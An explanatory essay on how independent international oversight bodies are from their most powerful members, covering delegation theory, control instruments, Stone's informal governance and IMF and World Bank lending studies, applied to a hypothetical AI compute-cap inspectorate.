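# How independent international oversight bodies are from their most powerful member states, and what this means for AI

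## What it means for an international body to be independent of its members

A common claim in political science is that international bodies keep their autonomy only where their work has low salience, meaning that their most powerful members care little about how it turns out. If the claim holds, governments will leave a postal union alone but put pressure on a weapons inspectorate. The claim matters for artificial intelligence because governments have set up a few international bodies for AI, researchers have proposed inspectorates for it, and the two most important states, the United States and China, care a great deal about the outcome.

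*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) lists several practical reasons why states create international bodies. A standing body builds up expertise that no member has alone, spares governments from renegotiating every detail, and makes promises more believable because someone other than the promising state checks them. In return, states give up some control, though people disagree about how much. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) recalls that protesters at the 1999 trade summit in Seattle attacked the World Trade Organization and its sister institutions as runaway bureaucracies, while other critics called the same institutions tools of the West. Both complaints are about independence, and assessing them requires a few definitions.

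### Principals, agents and an invented inspectorate

Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent, who then acts on the principal's behalf. Here, the member states are the principal and the international body is the agent. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal can revoke it. An actor counts as a principal only if it can both grant authority and revoke it, so a company or campaign group that influences an inspectorate is still a third party. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, adds that a grant nobody can revoke is abdication rather than delegation.

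Much international cooperation involves little or no delegation. Leaders at a G7 summit, for example, talk and sometimes agree, but they have given almost no authority to anyone in advance. Hooghe and Marks (2014) also distinguish delegation to an independent body from pooling, in which member states decide jointly under agreed voting rules. Most organisations contain both, with a council of governments above a secretariat made up of the permanent staff and their executive head. Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, makes the same distinction between the officials who staff an organisation and the government officials who use it. When people ask whether "the organisation" is independent, they usually mean the secretariat or a panel of experts or judges, since a council of ambassadors is hardly meant to be independent of the governments that sent them.

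Member states usually have to agree among themselves before they can instruct an international body. Tierney calls such a group a collective principal, and its voting rule determines which states can act for it. New orders to a NATO commander required unanimity. At the World Bank, a majority of shares was enough, which by Tierney's count could mean as few as eight governments. A powerful state that objects to an inspector but cannot win the vote has no formal remedy.

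Suppose forty states agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model, and set up an inspectorate to check compliance. Two of the forty host most of the large data centres. The treaty gives the inspectors the goal of finding any training run above the cap, and lets them choose which sites to visit, what to measure and whom to interview. This freedom is called discretion, and states grant it deliberately when they set a body's goal and let it choose the means.

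These inspectors have a great deal of formal freedom, but the two host states pay most of the budget in voluntary yearly instalments and lend most of the engineers, and the director's contract comes up for renewal every two years. The director knows that a surprise visit to a flagship site would put this support and the renewal at risk, and does not order one. Autonomy is the range of independent action that these controls leave open to the body, and the inspectors have little of it.

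Inspectors with little discretion can have more autonomy than inspectors with a lot of it. A treaty might list two hundred sites and require two visits a year to each, with a fixed checklist. The director might serve one seven-year term, with compulsory dues covering the costs. The inspectors would have almost no discretion, but no single member could easily stop an unwelcome visit or soften its result. Hawkins and colleagues make the general point that wide discretion under tight control can leave an agent less free than strict rules under loose control. Their example is the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose their sites but worked under constant pressure from the Security Council's members. Tierney studied the same inspectorates and concluded that the United States could do very little to shape their conduct in the run-up to the 2003 war. Pressure is easy to observe,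 but specialists can disagree about whether it worked, even in a famous episode.

Slack is independent action that the principal does not want. Its two main forms are shirking and slippage. Inspectors who skip the remote sites and copy out last year's figures are shirking. Slippage occurs when agents move policy towards their own preferences, as when inspectors who privately think the cap is too high start issuing public warnings about lawful runs just beneath it. A body can have a great deal of autonomy and no slack, because autonomy is the range of conduct open to it, including conduct it never engages in. States tolerate some slack because supervision takes money and attention even when the agent is honest.

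When the principal is a group of states, it can be hard to say what counts as slack. If thirty-eight members want flagship sites inspected and the two hosts do not, the hosts will complain of a runaway agency, even though the agency is doing what the members collectively asked. Tierney borrows a comparison from the political scientist David Lake. A liberal in a conservative district may dislike how his representative votes, but he cannot accuse the representative of shirking for siding with the district's majority.

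The timid director in the first design raises a different problem, called anticipated control. This is a body's habit of giving powerful states what they want before they ask. Because nobody ever gave an order, an outsider going through the files would find no veto, dismissal or budget cut, and might conclude that the body was independent. For Caughey et al. (2009), autonomy requires independence of both will and action, so an inspectorate whose staff simply shared one government's preferences would fail the test even if nobody restrained it. Their standard is more demanding, and it is harder to apply because an outsider can find the controls in a treaty and a budget but cannot directly observe what the staff want.

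### The instruments of control

States set up many of their controls over an international body while designing it. Members need a coalition to use some of these controls later, but a single rich state can use others by itself. This difference matters at least as much as the controls' formal strength.

The most basic influence on a body's independence is its mandate, the text that sets out what it may do. A narrow and detailed mandate usually leaves the body less discretion. The Security Council gets much of its reach from a vague mandate, which lets it act on any "threat to the peace". But a clear mandate also protects the staff. When members disagree about what the body should do next, officials can keep following the last instruction everyone agreed on until members agree to change it.

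Power over the head's job works mostly through what the head expects member states to do. A director who needs a second term has a reason to please whoever decides on it, and a right of dismissal strengthens that reason even if no one uses it. This pressure matters to the people who work under it, as David Lewis showed when he resigned in 2021 as executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Daugirdas and Linos report in *Back to Basics* (2023) that he urged colleagues to protect the secretariat so that it could work "without fear or favor", and that he called a strong and impartial secretariat the best protection against domination by individual states.

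Reporting duties let governments see early what the staff are doing and object before a finding becomes public. The UN's second Iraq inspectorate, for instance, had to report every three months, after consulting a college of twenty commissioners.

Votes and vetoes determine whether the collective principal can act. At the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, changes to the basic rules need 85 percent of the votes. When Tierney wrote, the United States was the only member with more than 15 percent, so only it could block a change without allies. Vetoes make a body hard to create, but also hard to recall once it exists, because any state with a veto can stop the others from issuing new orders. In this sense, an agent of the Security Council is safer from interference when the permanent members disagree.

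A member state can use funding to influence an international body without winning a vote. It can refuse to pay, as the United States did in the 1990s when it withheld its UN dues to force reform. Voluntary contributions are easier to withdraw than compulsory ones, and earmarking them gives the donor still more control, because it can fund a named project and so choose part of the programme without persuading anybody. Johnson interprets the growing use of earmarked funds in the UN system and the World Bank as an attempt by wealthy states to regain control they had lost elsewhere. States can also choose to limit this influence. Despite their poor relations, Iran and the United States set money aside in advance for the tribunal that settled claims between them, so that it could work as independently as possible.

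Staff independence depends partly on common rules and partly on who lends the people. Engineers on loan know that they will eventually go home and that their employers there will decide their promotions. The first Iraq inspectorate did not require its staff to sign the usual UN papers forbidding them to represent their home countries, and credible evidence later emerged that the United States had sent intelligence officers along with the inspectors.

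States can also influence a body less visibly, through the intelligence they give it. An inspectorate without its own satellites or spies depends on tips from states, which choose what to share. A body can reduce this dependence by collecting intelligence from several governments and employing its own analysts, as the first Iraq inspectorate did over American objections.

The final means of influence is leaving, and the threat of it strengthens the others. Leaving is easy when little else depends on the commitment, as when the United States withdrew in 2005 from a protocol that let an international court hear disputes over consular rights. Leaving the euro would be harder because so much other policy depends on membership. An inspectorate's other members can carry on without a small state, but if one of the two host states in the invented example left, the inspectorate would lose much of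 its budget and about half of what it had to inspect.

A body's independence therefore has to be described in relation to particular members. Bradley and Kelley point out that one member can have tight control over a body while another has almost none. They give the example of the World Bank, where the United States has strong controls and many other members have weak ones.

### Why a state would bother to use them

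A body is free in practice when its members don't use their controls over it. Two concepts, salience and outside options, help describe when a state will use them. Salience is how much a given state cares about the outcome of a decision or an issue. It varies between states and often between decisions, so an inspectorate may make ninety routine visits that no government cares about and one that matters to a president. An outside option is what a state can get by acting alone, or with others, if it leaves or ignores the body. A government with its own satellites can monitor foreign data centres without the inspectorate, so its threat to leave carries more weight than that of a small government that can't. Both ideas are central to the political scientist Randall Stone's theory of informal influence. Bradley and Kelley make a point close to the second when they argue that delegation burdens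 states differently mainly because of what each would have done without it.

They also describe roughly where salience tends to be high. States lose most by delegating authority over security, territory or a government's dealings with its own citizens, and much less by delegating authority over air-traffic rules or the post. Salience can change, since new technology can make a once minor subject important. Their examples are seabed mining and the development of space.

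The claim about low salience could be true for two reasons. Governments might give real freedom only to bodies whose work they expect not to care about, and restrict the rest from the start. Or they might give similar freedom to many bodies and take it back when a body's work starts to matter to them. The second possibility is more worrying for any body that looks independent today. Either way, a fair test has to measure salience separately from interference, because if an issue counts as unimportant whenever no powerful state intervenes, no case can refute the claim.

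Some evidence suggests that low salience does not fully explain why some international bodies are independent. Johnson found that when the staff of existing organisations help to design a new one, it tends to have fewer vetoes and other formal controls. She reports that the pattern remains after accounting for the possibility that governments simply cared less about those bodies. However, this finding concerns only the controls written into the design, and a body with no vetoes in its charter can still run out of money.

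### Four kinds of oversight work

A powerful state's influence over a body also depends on what the body needs from that state. Four of the eight types of authority that Bradley and Kelley distinguish correspond to the usual work of oversight.

Assessing evidence is the lightest task an international body can have. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, does no research of its own, but assesses existing studies and publishes reports that bind nobody. This work needs some money, but above all it needs data. A government has little to withhold when most of the evidence is in published journals, but if companies or ministries hold the evidence, a state can leave an assessment with little substance just by not sharing it.

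A body that sets standards depends on others to adopt them. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which issues international food standards, cannot compel anyone to follow them, and a standard has little effect if the largest markets ignore it. Sometimes another agreement makes the standards harder to ignore. World Trade Organization rules, for example, require a state that wants stricter food regulations than the Codex to produce scientific evidence for them.

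Verification means checking whether a state or company keeps an agreement, and inspection is the core of it. Inspection ranges from voluntary self-reporting to compulsory visits. Some inspectorates can only pass on what they collect, while others can declare that a state is in breach. Inspectors first need access to buildings, records and people, which the inspected state can physically refuse. They also need money for staff and travel, and often intelligence about where to look.

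An international court can usually hear a dispute only if the states involved accept its authority to do so, and it then depends on them to comply with the ruling. The International Court of Justice issues binding judgments in disputes between states but cannot enforce them itself. The winning state can turn to the Security Council, but any permanent member can block the request, and Bradley and Kelley noted in 2008 that the Council had never enforced a judgment of the court.

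### Autonomy, authority and effectiveness

The court shows that a body can have one kind of strength without the others. Autonomy is the room to act independently. Authority is what the body has a legal right to do, including whether its decisions bind anyone. Effectiveness is whether the problem it exists to address gets smaller.

In May 2006 the UN's Committee Against Torture called on the United States to close its detention centre at Guantánamo Bay. The committee was free to criticise the most powerful state in the world, but it had no power to close the centre. The Security Council is nearly the reverse. It can order sanctions or authorise war, but any one of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The invented inspectorate could easily end up in the committee's position. Even if it had a secure budget and a director nobody could remove, the two host states could refuse it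 entry to their data centres. It could then publish whatever it liked, but its reports would mostly be complaints about being refused entry.

An international body that is free to speak can have influence even without binding power. The inspectors in Iraq could report on compliance but not enforce it, yet Tierney argues that their reports made it much harder for the United States to assemble a coalition that would share the costs of the war. This influence depended on other governments believing that Washington had not written the reports.

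A body can also be effective without being independent. The G7 launched the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 as a small club, and the threat of losing access to American-controlled markets pushed countries to comply with American-inspired rules. According to Daugirdas and Linos, that threat eventually proved insufficient. The task force admitted Russia in 2003, obtained the Security Council's endorsement of its recommendations in 2005, and acquired a permanent secretariat whose staff have the protections of international civil servants.

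## Theories of when powerful states intervene and when they leave a body alone

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, approves routine loans by a simple majority of weighted votes. In the 2000s the United States held about 17 percent of those votes, so formally it could neither force a loan through nor block one. Randall Stone found that it could still win easier terms for governments it cared about, but that it usually left the staff alone. A theory of independence has to explain how the United States could have this influence and why it usually didn't use it.

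Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, proposes that international organisations run on two sets of rules at once, an arrangement he calls informal governance. Formal rules produce the ordinary decisions, and informal rules let powerful states make exceptions. He rejects the familiar complaints that bodies like the IMF are runaway bureaucracies or just tools of the strongest state. Governments would have no reason to keep giving authority to a runaway bureaucracy, he argues, and weaker states would have no reason to join a body that only served the strongest one.

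### Three kinds of power

*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone 2013) divides power into three kinds. A state has structural power when it has a good alternative to working through the organisation and the other members would be hurt if it took that alternative. The two host states of the invented AI inspectorate have this power even if they never mention leaving. Stone thinks a state uses it best when it never has to carry out the threat. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes, committee seats and other legal rights, and it determines what the body does in ordinary times. Informal power is the ability to get a result by going outside the normal channels, for instance by lobbying the head of the organisation, though doing so has drawbacks.

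States exercise informal power at the IMF through the managing director, who chairs the Executive Board and decides which proposals it considers. The Board cannot amend a loan proposal because the staff have already negotiated it with the borrower. It almost always approves these proposals unanimously, so a state can shape the result before the vote by influencing the managing director's proposal.

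Secrecy also helps a powerful state intervene. The directors who represent member states don't see the confidential briefs that the Fund's staff take into negotiations, but Stone reports that the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips. Senior US Treasury officials were also deeply involved in the negotiations over Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The United States therefore had private access to information that the rules kept from most members. Stone compares it to a minority shareholder who controls a company because the other shareholders don't make the effort. The United States also benefits from its large diplomatic corps and from having the Fund's headquarters in Washington.

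### The bargain between strong and weak states

The other members stay even though they know that powerful states intervene. To explain why, Stone starts with whether a state can credibly promise to follow a body's rules. A weak state can, because breaking the rules or leaving would hurt it badly. A powerful state with a good outside option can't credibly promise to follow them on decisions it cares intensely about, because everyone can see that it would do better by leaving.

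The powerful state may take temporary control when a decision strongly affects it. In return, weaker states get more formal control over ordinary decisions than their size alone would give them. Stone concludes in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that formal rules generally protect weaker states, while informal rules mainly serve powerful ones.

This bargain is informal, but the IMF's founders understood part of it. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) quotes the chief American negotiator, Harry Dexter White, who warned that votes in strict proportion to financial contributions would give one or two powers control of the Fund. He doubted that many countries would join under those terms.

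According to Stone, the Fund's staff make policy in ordinary times. The main shareholders agree on the Fund's long-term aims, such as prudent budgets and open trade, and the Fund recruits people who share them, so the shareholders have little reason to watch the staff closely. Conflicts arise when a shareholder wants the Fund to treat a friendly government more leniently than usual. Even then, the shareholder's own government may be divided. In 2001, the US State Department and National Security Council pushed for more lending to Argentina, while the Treasury was at first reluctant.

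High salience gives a state a reason to intervene only if the state also dislikes what the body is about to do. The IMF's ordinary work matters a good deal to the United States, but the staff are still free to do it as they see fit because they want much the same things as the United States does. A test of the claim that bodies are independent only where salience is low could therefore easily count a harmonious relationship as evidence against the claim if it measures salience but not disagreement.

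The bargain also depends on how much the leading state loses by intervening. In Stone's theory it loses mostly through bad publicity, along with the damage that each exception does to the body's reputation. If it loses too little, it will meddle routinely and the other members will get little from belonging. Stone's example is the IMF, which became so tilted towards American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. A leading state that loses too much may disengage, which also makes membership worth less to everyone else. Stone says this happened when the United States sidelined the UN Security Council after it failed to support American policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

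### Why managers are easier to influence than judges

States can make meddling harder or easier through the kind of authority they delegate. Executive discretion is the easiest kind to influence, because a manager who decides case by case, in private, can change a decision after a phone call and give a technical reason for the change.

Judges have to justify their rulings in public, with legal reasoning that is consistent with earlier rulings, and parties to a case can't legitimately lobby them. Stone therefore expects judicial bodies, such as the World Trade Organization's dispute panels, to be much better insulated from powerful states. Councils of states fall in between, since their deliberations are more open but a powerful member can still influence the agenda beforehand.

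The insulation has limits because judges must be appointed, and the United States later halted the trade organisation's appeals court by blocking appointments. Stone's argument concerns influence over particular decisions, but a state that can't influence a ruling may attack the court itself.

The distinction would matter a lot for an AI inspectorate. A director who chooses which data centres to visit has executive discretion, while a panel that has to publish its reasons for declaring a breach is closer to a court, though it can only judge the evidence that the director's inspectors collect.

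### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Stone. An international body takes 100 decisions in a year, all of them against its leading member. The state loses 1 unit from each of ninety decisions and 10 units from each of the other ten, so it loses 190 if it does nothing. It can override any decision, but it loses 4 units each time it does. Overriding one of the ninety would leave it 3 units worse off than accepting the decision, while overriding one of the ten leaves it 6 units better off. The state therefore overrides the ten important decisions, losing 40, and accepts the other ninety, losing 90, for a total loss of 130.

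Now suppose that membership is worth 150 units more to the state than its best alternative outside the body. The state stays as long as the burden it bears is less than 150 units.

| Important decisions | Cost of one override | Overrides | Total the state bears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 130 | Stays |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 190 | Leaves |
| 70 | 4 | 70 | 310 | Leaves |
| 70 | 1.7 | 70 | 149 | Stays |

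If the state loses 12 instead of 4 with each override, it stops interfering entirely but also leaves the body. When there are ten important decisions, any loss between 1 and 6 per override keeps the state in and limits it to ten overrides.

That range disappears when seventy decisions are important. The state then stays only if an override costs about 1.7 or less, and at that cost it overrides all seventy. If the other members would tolerate at most thirty overrides, rising salience has left no override cost that keeps everyone in.

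There are other ways to prevent overrides, but they have serious drawbacks. If the state lost more than 10 units by overriding the body, it would never do so, but it would bear losses of 730 units a year, so membership would have to be worth more than that. The members could instead remove the contested subjects from the mandate, which would end the conflict, but the body would no longer oversee the things people worry about.

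Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* reaches a related limit with a different formal model. In this model, informal arrangements can last where states have outside options and are only mildly tempted to cheat one another. Verdier illustrates it with the history of security agreements, where he finds that the polarisation of power correlates with the formality of agreements.

### Authority that comes from expertise

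Stone's theory is mainly about states, while Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore focus on the staff of international bureaucracies. They identify two sources of the staff's independent power, as quoted in Gehring (2023), *International Organizations as Group Actors*. One is the legitimacy of "rational-legal authority", meaning that people accept a decision because competent officials reached it by impersonal rules. The other is control over technical expertise and information.

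A government may not know what it wants until somebody has told it how large a problem is, which can be a serious challenge to any theory built on what states want. If the staff of an AI inspectorate decide how to count the computing power used in a training run, governments will argue about breaches in the units the staff chose. Experts may even decide which issues count as important, in which case salience depends partly on the body's own work. Barnett and Finnemore add that a body can act independently without acting against states, for instance by interpreting its mandate in ways that governments didn't foresee but don't mind.

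Public-choice economists assume that IMF staff want bigger budgets and more influence, so they predict that the IMF will impose the most conditions when a borrower is most desperate. Stone tested this prediction on loans from 1992 to 2002 and found little support for it.

Expertise gives staff the most power when governments have none of their own. A small country's finance ministry may have to rely on IMF analysis that the US Treasury can easily check for itself. So the argument from expertise could hold for most members of a body but not for the most powerful ones.

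### Design and divided members

Hawkins and colleagues treat independence as something that states largely choose when they create a body. At its strongest, their approach can explain independence on issues that matter a great deal to powerful states, which is nearly the opposite of the low-salience claim. An inspectorate's reports are useful only if other states believe them, so a powerful state might accept real limits on its own influence because it cares so much about the issue.

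Disagreement among members also protects a body by giving its staff more room to choose. Suppose three states must set a limit on a scale from 0 to 10, and they prefer 2, 5 and 8. If new instructions need unanimity, the staff can choose any limit from 2 to 8, because any replacement would be worse for at least one state. If the states' preferences converge to 4, 5 and 6, the staff can only choose a limit from 4 to 6. Under majority voting, the staff can only choose 5 in either case, because two of the three states would vote to move any other limit towards it.

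Copelovitch (2014) applies this reasoning to the IMF. He argues that its five largest shareholders at the time (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and France) controlled lending together, so researchers who study only American interests miss the effect of disagreements among the five. As Malis and colleagues describe the argument, the staff gain autonomy when the five disagree, though the votes behind each position still matter.

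Stone concludes nearly the opposite. He attributes the IMF's autonomy to its shareholders' basic agreement about economic policy, and points out that governments delegate much less where their conflicts are deep and lasting. European states, for example, gave the European Union wide authority in areas where their interests broadly match, but only a limited role in foreign policy.

Both could be right about different stages. States that expect a lasting quarrel will be reluctant to create a strong body, but once a body exists, a quarrel among its members makes it harder for them to restrain it. An inspectorate that the United States and China founded during a friendly period might become freer from formal instructions as relations worsened, but it would also lose the informal protection of having two powerful members who both wanted it to work.

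### Independence from procedure

Many international bodies have hardly any staff of their own, and committees of government officials make nearly all their decisions. Gehring argues that even in these bodies, procedures can produce decisions that we couldn't predict by simply adding up the members' wishes. A group can form shared beliefs through a scientific committee, and it can commit itself to fixed criteria and later apply them to cases nobody had in mind when it adopted them.

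Giesen, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy*, explain how an international organization could gain autonomy even if every official serves only their own government. The main council asks a specialised committee to prepare a decision. Governments send officials who know the subject, and the committee's narrow mandate keeps them focused on it. They look for a proposal that is technically sound and acceptable to their governments. When it reaches the council, any state that wants to change it has to reopen a compromise that every member's own expert has accepted, and most states don't think that is worth the trouble.

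They examined 20 organisations in financial regulation and environmental protection, and found that the committee systems generally met the conditions for this process. This is evidence only that the process could operate widely. Their evidence that it affects decisions comes from a case study of the convention that protects the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic, where they traced a decision that members' preferences alone could not explain.

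It is unclear how far this would apply to a subject that heads of government follow closely. A state that cares about the outcome can instruct its expert before the committee meets, and some scholars regard the European Union's committees as merely miniature councils. The process probably works best where governments haven't yet decided what they want, so salience matters here too. But a powerful state might not notice the issue early enough to instruct its expert.

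### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, think this attention to staff and procedure is misplaced. They accept the low-salience claim without qualification. A body's voting rules and lending criteria are, in Stone's description of their view, a polite fiction, and they matter only because they reflect who is strong. If realists are right, an observer can't use a long record of independent decisions to predict what will happen when the stakes rise.

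Stone objected that weak states would not join such a body. A realist can reasonably reply that powerful states will set the terms of trade or security whether or not a weak state takes part, and that joining with little influence can be better than staying out. Weak states might then join voluntarily even if powerful states dominated the body almost completely.

Both accounts predict intervention on the most important decisions, so decisions of moderate importance are a better test of which account is right. In the worked example, the formal rules mean that an override would harm the leading state by 4 units, so it will let stand a decision that harms it by 3, even though it could stop it. If the rules are only a fiction, such decisions shouldn't survive.

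### Control without visible intervention

All these theories must account for anticipated control, the problem of the timid director. Political scientists worked out its logic in a debate about the US Congress and its regulatory agencies. Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* described the usual evidence for the agencies' independence: Congress seldom held oversight hearings and gave little attention to appointments and budgets, and its members often knew very little about what the agencies did.

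But an agency that reliably gave Congress what it wanted would produce the same record, since Congress would have no reason to hold hearings. Wikisum's *Bureaucratic discretion or Congressional control*, a graduate-student summary of a later article by Weingast and Moran, says that independent and dominated agencies are usually "observationally equivalent".

*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) tested the two views by studying the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection, and reported substantial evidence of systematic influence by Congress. AIER, an American free-market think tank, compares Congress's power over agencies to a club behind the door, which works without being swung. Congress openly used this power against the commission around 1979, when it publicly attacked the commission's investigations and directed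 its budget and activities in minute detail. Even that episode is ambiguous, because open punishment can mean either that an agency had escaped control or that those controlling it had changed their minds about what they wanted.

In a reply summarised in Wikisum's *Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that theories of this kind assume control and then show how it might work. They establish that silent control is possible, but give no reason to expect it in a particular case. Members of Congress have limited time and care about re-election, so they may let an agency drift if voters won't notice. Anyone who treats every quiet period as proof of obedience, or as proof of freedom, makes their theory impossible to refute.

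The same thing happens in international bodies. Stone writes that the IMF's Board has indirect influence over loan conditions because the staff usually anticipate its objections, and that management sounds members out before it brings a programme to a vote. In the worked example, suppose the staff know that the leading state loses 4 units whenever it overrides a decision. They soften each of the ten important decisions until the state loses only 4 units from it. The state now has nothing to gain from overriding them, so interventions fall from ten to none, while its total loss stays at 130 (90 plus 40).

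A powerful state can influence a body's staff even if they do not fear it. Malis and colleagues built a model of a development bank whose staff want only to get projects approved and to avoid the embarrassment of a rejection. The staff investigate a project, decide whether to recommend it, and share what they know if they do. Members then vote. Suppose the leading state holds 16 percent of the votes, roughly the American share at the World Bank. A project it supports needs only about 40 percent of the remaining votes to reach a majority, while a project it opposes needs about 60 percent. The staff therefore set a lower standard for projects the leading state likes and a higher one for projects it dislikes, even though it has not asked them to.

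The model also complicates the argument from expertise. As the staff become more expert, the other members trust their reports more and the leading state's votes matter less, so the staff stop favouring its projects. The leading state can gain from better staff up to a point, but beyond that point the organisation is worth less to it, and it may leave.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In the main version, the leading state doesn't care at all whether projects help development, and the staff care only about getting them approved. Inspectors, unlike these staff, might not need a majority to report what they found. A treaty that let them publish without a vote would remove this reason to shade their conclusions, but not the fear of losing money or access.

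### How to tell obedience from freedom

A lack of visible interference can mean either that a body is independent or that it already obeys the powerful state, so the useful evidence comes from changes and comparisons. The best test is probably a case where what the state wants changes while the facts and the body's mandate stay the same. If a new government takes office in Washington and a body's findings shift towards that government's views within months, without new evidence, the body was probably obeying the previous government too.

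A change in the controls can be just as informative. A director who becomes noticeably bolder after winning a final term, or a body that becomes more critical after getting secure funding, was presumably holding back before. In the worked example, if an override hurt the leading state by 8 instead of 4, obedient staff would let the ten decisions hurt it twice as much, while staff who had always ignored its wishes would change nothing.

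The model of the development bank suggests checking whether staff apply the same standards to projects that a powerful state supports and those it opposes. If the projects it supported turn out worse on average, the staff probably held them to a lower standard, though this doesn't mean that the state wanted bad projects. For an inspectorate, the equivalent signs would be weaker evidence behind findings that suit a powerful member, or longer delays before findings that don't.

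Shared beliefs are harder to rule out. Staff who sincerely agree with a powerful state look obedient, and only a disagreement over something important can show whether they are. The clearest single sign of independence is a published finding that hurts a powerful state on an issue it cares about, from a body the state could have punished. Such findings are rare, which is one reason the debate continues.

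### Predictions on which the theories differ

- When a decision is of middling importance, Stone expects a powerful state to live with an unwelcome result because overriding it costs too much. Realists expect the state to get what it wants whenever it has a preference.

- When a decision is very important and the body disagrees with a powerful state, Stone and the realists both expect the state to prevail or walk out. Barnett and Finnemore would expect expert authority to win some of these disputes, at least where governments lack experts of their own. Gehring and his co-authors would expect some agreed committee proposals to survive.

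- When leading states fall out with each other, the theory of divided members predicts more freedom for a body that already exists. Stone predicts that governments will delegate less authority to begin with.

- Stone expects influence at the IMF to take the form of leniency for important friends, and only when those friends urgently need a loan. Realists would expect the general rules to be tilted too. Kleine, in a study that Stone discusses, argues that European governments depart from their voting rules to help governments in political trouble at home. On her account a small state should also benefit.

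- As staff become more expert, Barnett and Finnemore's argument implies growing independence. Malis and colleagues predict the same up to a point, after which the leading state may leave.

- As power spreads among more states, Stone expects bodies to become more formal, more transparent and more like courts if their members want to keep cooperating closely. Realists expect decisions to follow the wishes of the new powers whatever the procedures say.

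- When a subject suddenly becomes important, Stone's theory predicts more intervention, and possibly the collapse of the bargain if the conflicts become too frequent. The argument from credibility predicts that states will sometimes protect the body more strongly, because they now have more to gain from reports that their rivals believe.

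## Statistical studies of influence over international organisations

Most statistical tests of these predictions use the IMF and the World Bank, because lending leaves records that researchers can count. Both lenders attach conditions to their loans, such as a cap on government borrowing or the sale of a state company, and borrowers usually want fewer of them. If a country that matters to the United States gets easier conditions than a similar country that doesn't, someone has probably relaxed the standard for it. Research on the IMF came first because for a long time the World Bank didn't publish the conditions of individual programmes. Clark and Dolan (2021) later used a neglected data set to test for the same favouritism at the Bank in *Pleasing the Principal*.

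### Loan conditions at the IMF

Stone tested his theory of informal governance on the 96 countries that had IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted their conditions into nineteen categories, from limits on public debt to banking reform and privatisation, and counted how many categories the Fund would check at each review. In an average month the count was six. He counted categories rather than individual conditions because he wanted to know how much of a government's policy the Fund was trying to control. A count of individual conditions can get very large, as with Ukraine's programme, which had 227 on the eve of the country's financial collapse in 1998.

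Researchers can observe loan conditions only in countries that got a loan, which can distort the comparison. If the Fund turns away a badly run country but accepts an equally badly run American ally, the ally's programme will need many conditions, so being an American ally will seem to make the terms harsher. Stone therefore modelled entry into a programme separately, as the country's decision to ask and the Fund's decision to agree. He used the estimated probabilities as measures of each side's bargaining power.

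Stone found that American influence narrowed the range of conditions the IMF attached to its loans, but only for countries that were both important to the United States and in enough economic trouble to ask for its help. In ordinary cases the IMF adapted its conditions to local circumstances and to political opposition inside the borrowing country. This fits Stone's theory better than the realist view, since a state that always got its way could secure narrower conditions for these countries even when they weren't in serious trouble. A realist could answer that the United States had no preference about the conditions until they were.

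The United States exercised almost all of this influence. Stone's earlier work on Africa had found that France and Britain intervened for some of their former colonies, but his later interviews at the Fund suggested that this happened only in Africa. Elsewhere the United States rebuffed other governments that tried to intervene, including Japan when it tried to interfere in the programmes for Indonesia and South Korea.

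The effect of a country's importance to the United States is hard to separate from the effects of its other characteristics. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland addressed this problem in a 2015 study, cited by Clark and Dolan, by looking at temporary members of the UN Security Council. These members hold ten of the fifteen seats, which rotate among countries for two-year terms. A seat gives even a small country a vote that the United States may want, and the timing has little to do with the country's finances. They found that temporary members received 30 percent fewer conditions on their IMF programmes. They explain this as a trade in which the borrower offers political support and the United States intervenes at the IMF on its behalf.

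Copelovitch studies the IMF's five largest shareholders together. He measures each government's interest in a borrower by how much its own commercial banks have lent there, since a default would hurt those banks. This lets him check whether the five had similar stakes.

Private firms may also seek influence on their own behalf. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, matched American lobbying records with data on IMF programmes. Programmes tended to have more conditions, including financial and labour-market ones, when financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking, and fewer when the same firms lobbied more broadly. In 2008 Stone had predicted that American influence would only reduce conditions, because the Fund's ordinary policies already suited private firms. The link between banking lobbying and more conditions seems to conflict with that prediction, although the firms may have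 been reacting to programmes already under negotiation.

There is little doubt that the United States influences the IMF. In *The International Monetary Fund*, Steinwand and Stone (2007) reviewed the quantitative research and found substantial evidence of major-power influence at every stage, from which countries enter a programme to how the Fund enforces it. But a lenient programme looks the same in the data whether an American official asked for it or the staff offered it unprompted.

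### Silent control at the World Bank

Clark and Dolan's study comes closest to directly testing anticipated control. It examines, from 2005 to October 2018, the World Bank's general budget support loans, which make up about a quarter of the Bank's lending. A government normally has to carry out a loan's conditions before the Board approves the money, so any leniency has to be in the conditions themselves rather than in later enforcement.

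One study of World Bank lending measured a borrower's closeness to the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly. When a country voted with the United States more often than usual, the Bank required fewer reforms, in fewer and less demanding policy areas.

Borrowers could get easier terms from the World Bank by trading votes for favours, with American officials then pressing the Bank on their behalf. If so, a country on the UN Security Council should get easier terms, because it has more to trade. Clark and Dolan found that a council seat made no difference to World Bank conditions, and their interviews with the Bank's leaders and staff produced no evidence that the United States actively intervened to change those conditions.

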